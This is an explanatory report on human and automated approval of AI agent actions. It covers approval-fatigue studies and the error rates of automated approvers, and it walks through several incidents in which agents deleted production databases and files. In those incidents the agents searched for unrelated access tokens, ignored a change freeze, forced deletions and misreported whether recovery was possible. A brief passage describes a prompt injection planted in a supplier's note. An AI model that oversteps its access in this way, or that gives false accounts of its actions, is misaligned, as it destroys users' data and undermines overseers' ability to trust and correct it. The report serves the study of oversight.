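|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | The reviewer sees both deletions together | The agent may change the plan later |
| Every step | The reviewer gets five separate requests | Many prompts, and the combined effect is easy to miss |
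| High-risk steps | The reviewer gets requests for steps 3, 4 and 5 | Depends on correct risk labels |
| Small trial | The agent clears a few volumes, then waits | Misses rare harm and harm that appears after the wait |

Limiting approval to high-risk steps can still produce many prompts, as the replay of recorded runs showed.

A trial limits the damage but may not reveal the problem. Suppose a company wants to clear 200 unattached volumes, ten of which are still in occasional use. A trial on ten randomly chosen volumes has a 41% chance of including one that someone needs. If it does, the company would still have to wait until the owner next looked for the data, which could take three months for the finance archive.

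Operators can combine these forms. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system that shows the user a plan and starts work only after the user has accepted or edited it. If the agent needs a new plan midway, it has to get approval again. Developers also label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before an always-irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and doesn't ask before a never-irreversible one, such as scrolling. For a "maybe" action, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. The developers removed the user from the system for automated benchmark tests, so those scores measure task completion and don't show whether approval prevents harm.

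In long tasks, the timing of checks also affects how much work a mistake wastes. A user who checks only at the end may have to redo nearly everything. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimize the expected total time. The model assumes that a user who finds a mistake traces it to its source and corrects it, and that the agent then redoes the later steps.

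They tested the model with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Checking along the way reduced the average completion time by 13.5% compared with checking once at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. However, the model measures mistakes only by the time they waste. An irreversible step needs a check before it runs, even if a later check would be more efficient.

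### What the approver needs to see

A request can look harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the reviewer has to know what the report contains to see the problem.

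To find out which information helps, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
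| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The results support showing the history, but it is less certain that the consequence statement helps. After adjustment, the statement reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each display.

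The statements in the study were also always correct. In a separate test, the software that finds these consequences detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on its summaries could therefore miss the rest, even after reading every prompt carefully.

Many real approval prompts explain little about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that in 31 of them, a prompt that didn't explain an action's effects contributed to the incident. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

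For step 4 of the storage plan, a useful request would state that the snapshot is the only remaining copy of a volume the agent has just deleted, that no retention rule protects it, and how much money deleting the snapshot would save. The request should also go to someone who knows what the volume was for, because an engineer who has never heard of the finance archive might approve even a clear request.

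Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of these change. By the same logic, a changed plan should need new approval if it adds a risky step, affects more items, costs more or relies on a condition that no longer holds. Approval to delete five named volumes shouldn't cover a sixth that the agent finds later.

Some approvals stay in force after the action they were first given for. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. Permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can still ask for approval again if a command resembles one the user has approved but looks riskier.

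A refusal also needs a clear scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If a reviewer refuses to let the storage agent delete a snapshot, the agent might instead shorten the company's retention period for snapshots. The reviewer should therefore forbid the loss of the archive, not just one command that would cause it.

### When asking is worth the interruption

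A simple rule compares the harm that a review is expected to prevent with the cost of the review. An agent should ask if:

p × L × c > k

Here p is the probability that the step causes harm, L is the size of the resulting loss, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful step, and k is the loss from the interruption. k includes the reviewer's time, the delay and the harmless steps the reviewer wrongly refuses.

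Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone needs the data in a snapshot, and losing it would cost $20,000. The expected loss from deleting the snapshot is $1,000. If the reviewer catches half of all harmful steps and an interruption costs $2, asking for approval prevents an expected loss of $500, far more than the interruption costs. A routine command with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss has an expected loss of only $1. Asking would prevent 50 cents of that, which is less than the interruption costs.

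The calculation changes if frequent prompts make the reviewer less attentive. Suppose the agent deletes one such snapshot a day and runs 100 routine commands, and that asking about all of them lowers the catch rate from 50% to 10%:

| Policy | Expected loss prevented | Cost of interruptions | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the deletion only | $500 | $2 | $498 |
| Ask about everything | $110 | $202 | −$92 |

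Asking about every command prevents less harm than asking only about the non-routine ones, even before counting the reviewer's time. Prompts for routine commands prevent about $10 in losses, but they make the reviewer worse at preventing the loss of the snapshot, and this adds $400 in losses.

The rule for adding one more prompt therefore needs another term:

p × L × c > k + Δc × R

Δc is the amount by which the extra prompt lowers the catch rate, and R is the total expected loss from the other steps under review. If the fall from 50% to 10% is spread evenly over 100 prompts, each prompt lowers the catch rate by 0.4 percentage points. If R is $1,000, each prompt adds $4 in expected loss by reducing attention, twice the direct cost of the interruption.

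*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating reviewers who tire. In the simulation, sending them more actions beyond some point makes the system less safe. Studies of people are needed to measure how quickly real reviewers' attention falls.

The rule determines whether asking for approval is better than letting the step run, but not whether asking reduces the expected loss enough. With a catch rate of 50%, the company still expects to lose $500 per deletion after paying for a review. Keeping the snapshot for another three months might cost much less.

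### Trust in a plan and the ability to spot a bad one

People may trust a plan without being able to judge it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model. Participants supervised the agent on six simulated tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither.

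The group that could do neither is the easiest to interpret, because everyone in it saw the same plans:

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book two flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
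| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Participants' trust was high whether or not the plan worked. The currency plan put two trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step and skipped a trade. The tutorial had explained this limit, but nearly nine in ten participants trusted the plan. The credit card plan is weaker evidence of poor judgement because it usually led to the right result despite its flaw.

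Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but worsened the good plans, whose average quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Participants involved in both planning and execution reported a higher mental workload.

Approving a plan isn't always enough. In the Japan trip task, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. When participants could correct individual actions, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%, but most participants still didn't fix the problem.

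A better display can increase users' confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in a standard list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it showed prominent green checkmarks next to requirements that had not been met. Many participants also did the task themselves in a browser to check the agent's answer, which busy users may not do.

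### Rules that people set in advance

Users can avoid repeated decisions by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this with two alternatives among 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

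| Method | Average number of prompts | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A language model chooses which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules for four kinds of consequence | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the assistant was working, and participants then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

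Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this study. The language model sent all seven out-of-scope actions to the user and skipped eight of the other prompts, but participants blocked no more than those who were asked to approve every action. The sessions may have been too short for fatigue to matter, since even 18 decisions took less than two and a half minutes on average.

The experiment has other limits. An action outside the task isn't necessarily harmful, and some participants may have wanted it. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group that set rules, so assignment to groups was not fully random. Still, the results are a reason not to count "ask" as a safety rule in itself, because its effect depends on how people respond.

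### Approval rates and fatigue

Anthropic's own data show that users of its coding agent approve nearly every permission request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

These rates don't show how many bad requests people missed. If 3% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and so would a careless one who rejected 3% at random. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so a tool shouldn't take it as permission to approve similar actions automatically.

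Anthropic therefore measured how often people reject a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

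The decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start. The testers were also working on a test project, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files.

The catch rate was far lower than in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where volunteers rejected 45% of forbidden requests even with the least informative display. Those volunteers had no other task, and half of the requests they reviewed were bad. Anthropic's testers were trying to write software and saw one bad request among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. An operator who takes c from a study where bad requests are common will probably overestimate how much reviews prevent.

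Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another design. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they can spot dangerous plans, which participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* rarely did.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that ran under automatic approval. Some users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

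### Automated approvers

Some developers now use a language model to make many of these decisions. Claude Code's *auto mode* works in stages:

1. Reading files, editing files inside the project and actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set can run without further checks.
2. A model quickly decides whether any other action might be dangerous, and errs on the side of blocking it.
3. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision.
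4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real unauthorized actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
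| Both decisions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second decision removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. If the check missed nine of them, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

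The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' responses. This makes it harder for the agent or a planted instruction to influence the model's decision, but the model may also miss facts it needs. In the storage plan, the new snapshot's identifier first appears in a tool response. When the agent later tries to delete that snapshot, the model can't directly confirm that the snapshot contains the finance archive.

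Anthropic also tested auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands and allowed 116. The human testers had caught only six of those 116, so adding an inattentive person after the automated check would have helped very little.

All these figures are self-reported by a company that sells the product. Some of the tests involved outsiders, but they don't settle how well auto mode works in general:

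- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created artificial attacks on the approver. Anthropic improved it in response, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.
- Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average when the latest models ran without permission checks, so auto mode had little room to improve the result.
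- In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode and a language model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

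An automated approver may do better if it can see what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that first runs the command in a sandbox and gets a short report of its effects. In one case, a user asked an agent to run a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which gave the approver reason to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the necessary part.

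The reports were 99.4% smaller than the full records of what the commands did. Including them raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents and didn't increase the median approval time. A sandbox still can't reveal effects on outside services it doesn't contain. Blocking an action may also prevent the agent from finishing its task, just as automated critics sometimes disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

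### What official and institutional guidance asks for

Partnership on AI recommends stronger monitoring when stakes are high, when actions are irreversible, or when an agent's design gives it more freedom through *affordances* such as choosing and combining tools during a task or keeping memory between sessions. It recommends checks before actions, during execution and across several steps, but warns that poorly adjusted monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive the alerts.

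IMDA's framework suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and letting users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organization can require the reviewer to justify the decision in writing. If no reviewer is available, the system should deny the action by default.

IMDA also advises organizations to track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Few overrides or very fast responses may be signs of careless approval, but reviewers would also rarely need to override a reliable agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to measure more directly how many reviewers catch. It also proposes rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve.

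Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover an agent that only tidies a company's cloud storage.

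## Records of deployed agents and their accidents

Developers can count what their agents do in ordinary use, but these counts contain little information about harm. Accident reports by users, journalists and researchers describe harm in detail, though they cover far fewer actions and only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies build agents on its language model, Claude. Claude itself labeled each call, using the instructions and conversation that came before it:

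| Label | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent seems to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person seems to take part in some way | 73% |
| The action seems irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes counted a person as taking part when none did. The researchers checked its labels by hand and found this error, though Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that no person took part. The error can occur when the conversation contains a user's message that the agent is only analysing.

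The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If each call independently had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, which would leave many runs with none and some with dozens. Anthropic couldn't measure this clustering because it had no reliable way to link API requests into whole sessions.

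The figure also depends on what the sample contains. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many edits easy to undo. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than agents, a job with hundreds of small edits counts for more than one with a single consequential payment. Claude also lacked some of the information that determines whether an action can be undone, such as a retention rule in a customer's cloud account, and couldn't reliably distinguish real calls from tests.

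Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for similar actions. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. A group of calls that planted code to steal access keys averaged 6.0, but Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were safety tests. The analysis left out types of action that only a few customers used, so it could miss a rare but dangerous one.

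People took part in 87% of the tool calls in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. Monitoring lets users stop an agent that is making mistakes, but an irreversible call may take effect before the user has read it.

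Anthropic reported that by August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. It also reported that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

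Trębacz and colleagues call these figures illustrative, because the proportions depend on the task and on how restrictive the sandbox is. The seven refusals are not a count of dangerous actions, because the reviewer caught about 90% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It also did not review actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still destroy any file it has permission to edit. The refusal rate of 0.07% therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8%, which covers irreversible actions whether or not they were dangerous.

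### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The loss of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 is unusually well documented, because both the customer and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had did not match what the system expected.
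3. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, and looked for an access token that would let it do so.
4. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
5. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
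6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest backup that PocketOS could still find was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at car rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that he announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said in the same report that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after getting in touch with Crane. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters.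 The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

The two companies agree on the central event but not on everything around it:

| Claim in Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|
| One API request from an agent deleted a production volume | Agrees |
| The token gave access to far more than the company intended | Agrees that it covered the whole account |
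| Railway offered no narrower tokens | Disagrees. Tokens for one project or environment existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| The backups were gone | Disagrees. They were hidden, and other copies existed |
| The agent was working in staging and met a credential mismatch | Says only that it was trying to fix something unrelated |
| The company had created the token only to manage domains | Does not mention this |

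The last two rows are based on Crane's account. The agent ran on the customer's side, so Railway could see the request that reached its servers but probably learned about the agent's task from his post. Both companies make a valid argument about tokens. A token limited to staging would have prevented the accident. But the project tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act, not which operations it can perform, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

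Before the accident, customers had 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane's post became widely known for what he calls the agent's written confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this text afterwards, in answer to an accusing question. It could have written a fluent explanation from the record of the run whether or not that explanation matched what had led to the deletion.

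Some of the agent's confession can be checked against other evidence. The agent says it did not open Railway's documentation, and a log would show whether it did. The rule it quotes most fully forbids destructive Git commands, but deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command, so the agent admits to more than that rule covers. Its claim that it guessed is plausible but can't be confirmed from the text alone.

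Similar behaviour elsewhere gives better support for Crane's sequence. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. The log also includes attempts to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic distinguishes between overeager agents, which go beyond what the user would approve, and honest mistakes about how far an action's effects extend. If Crane's account is right, the agent at PocketOS was overeager and also misjudged how far the effects of its action extended.

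### Four other losses

About nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Adversa AI, a security company, dates the deletion to 18 July 2025 and reports that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion.

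When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable deletion as permanent, which is another reason to check an agent's account of an accident against the system itself. Replit soon began offering separate databases for development and production.

In July 2026, a developer lost the database of a personal website through a command that sounds harmless. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command in the database management program Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure.

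To make the comparison, Prisma can use a *shadow database*, a temporary database that it empties and rebuilds from a saved list of changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared because the outdated list did not include them. The site lost its users, reviews and almost 130 catalogue entries, though the developer could restore much of the content from backups and other sources.

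The details of this case come from one Reddit post, but the failure is real enough that Prisma has redesigned its software. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces that Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database.

Also in July 2026, several users reported that Codex, running on GPT-5.6, had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost everything on his Mac and acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to it. Another user's agent ran destructive tests that emptied database tables.

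Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of such deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. According to OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, GPT-5.6 sometimes takes actions the user did not ask for, but at low absolute rates.

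User approval did not prevent a loss at Mergify, a software company. An engineer had 29 *worktrees*, separate working copies of a project, and Claude offered to clean them up. The engineer replied "Yeah go ahead", expecting Claude to identify the outdated copies and perhaps show a list. Instead, Claude deleted all 29 with an option that forces removal.

Git refuses to delete a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the `--force` option is used. The agent had needed this option for the first removal, where the folder was already missing, and then used it on every other worktree. Afterwards it correctly assured the engineer that the branches still existed, but the half-finished work had never been committed to a branch and was lost.

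### Which checks would have stopped them

The following table is a hindsight judgment about the five cases, based on the published accounts. Nobody has rerun the accidents with the checks in place.

| Check | PocketOS | Replit | Shadow database | Personal folder | Worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecast | Yes, if it recognized the volume as production | Unclear | Yes, if it included Prisma's reset | Yes, if it worked out the real folder | Yes, if it looked for unsaved work |
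| Correct reversibility label | Yes, if the gate covered direct web requests | Perhaps not, because rollback worked | Yes, if it depended on the database address | Yes | Yes, if it depended on the force option |
| Narrower access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by forbidding the force option |
| Rehearsal | No, because staging already served this purpose | Yes, on a separate database | Yes, on a copy | Yes, on a disposable machine | Yes, without the force option |
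| Approval step | Yes, if the request named production | Yes, if software enforced it | Doubtful | Only if the request showed the real folder | No, unless it listed each worktree |
| Separate backup | Limited the loss | Rollback limited the loss | Limited the loss | Could have limited the loss | Could have limited the loss |

Every "yes" for forecasting depends on a fact that became obvious only afterwards. A forecaster reviewing the shadow database command would have had to know both how Prisma treats the address and that this address belonged to the live site, since neither fact alone would have raised an alarm.

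Reversibility labels would have needed the same attention to detail, since a label attached to the name "migrate diff" would probably have described a harmless comparison. In the Replit case, a gate that allows reversible actions might have let the deletion through even with a perfect label, because rollback could repair it. Such a gate would need a separate rule to protect production data or enforce the freeze.

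The PocketOS row for rehearsal shows how a test environment can fail. Staging is meant to keep mistakes harmless, but the agent could find a token that worked outside it. A more elaborate copy of the system would have been just as unsafe if the agent could still find that token.

The effect of requiring approval is hard to judge because three of the accidents already involved something like it. Lemkin had told the agent to wait for permission, and Crane's company had written safety rules for its agent, but software didn't block the call in either case. At Mergify, the user approved a smaller and more vaguely described action than the one the agent took. A prompt asking to run "migrate diff" against a database would also have looked routine to many developers.

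Narrower access would have stopped all five accidents without anyone having to predict the mistake. It would also have prevented some useful work. The developer of the personal website wanted an agent that could repair the live database, and an agent with a read-only account could only have suggested repairs.

The choice of cases exaggerates this advantage, though. Only agents with access to production can cause production losses, so every agent in a collection of such losses had that access. The table would also omit any similar deletions that forecasts or approval prompts had stopped, even if there were thousands. The five cases show that broad access was enough for a serious loss, but not which check would prevent the most harm for a given amount of lost work.

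The companies mostly responded with changes that work like limits on access. Railway delayed deletions, Replit separated its databases and Prisma removed the dangerous commands. None of these changes requires an agent to better understand the consequences of its actions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated its documentation to steer users towards safer permission modes and was adding further safeguards.

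### What accident collections can't measure

Several groups have collected far more than five cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. The Replit deletion is an example of harm that happened. Researchers also used an email to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, but that attack counts only as possible harm because no customer was known to have suffered from it. Counting both kinds together would overstate how many people agents have harmed.

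*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 547 confirmed failures that users of coding agents reported on GitHub. The most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks, not from attacks. The same is true of all five cases here, but the data is biased towards that result because people use GitHub to report bugs, while a company that suffers an attack may report it privately or never discover it.

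The proportions in these collections also don't measure risk. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the reports that mention whether the user could recover the files describe a partly or completely permanent loss. The share among all agents' file mistakes may be lower, because someone who quickly restores a file has little reason to report it.

The number of accidents is also uncertain. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 deletions as a handful of cases, but OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, refers to users affected globally. The entry's summary was written by an AI system from press reports, so it adds no independent evidence about the number.

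How often an accident could have happened matters just as much. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of file accidents, or about 28%. If about a quarter of all sessions used automatic approval, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, we would expect a share close to that even if the setting made no difference. The two figures cover different products and periods, and many reports may not mention the setting, so they can't show whether automatic approval makes accidents more likely.

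Records of near misses would help show which checks work, but developers publish only selected examples. Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 *pods*, the units in which Kubernetes runs software, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic's automated approver flagged the commands before they ran. Readers can't judge how reliable the approver is from such an example without knowing how many similar commands it let through.

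Some accidents go unnoticed by both the agent and the user. In 68% of the file accidents where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so the user could not rely on it for a warning. Where reports state whether the affected user noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% remained unaware. The last group is probably much larger, because people who don't know that they have lost a file can't report it. To find such losses, an operator would have to compare the agent's log with an independent record of which files existed before the agent started.
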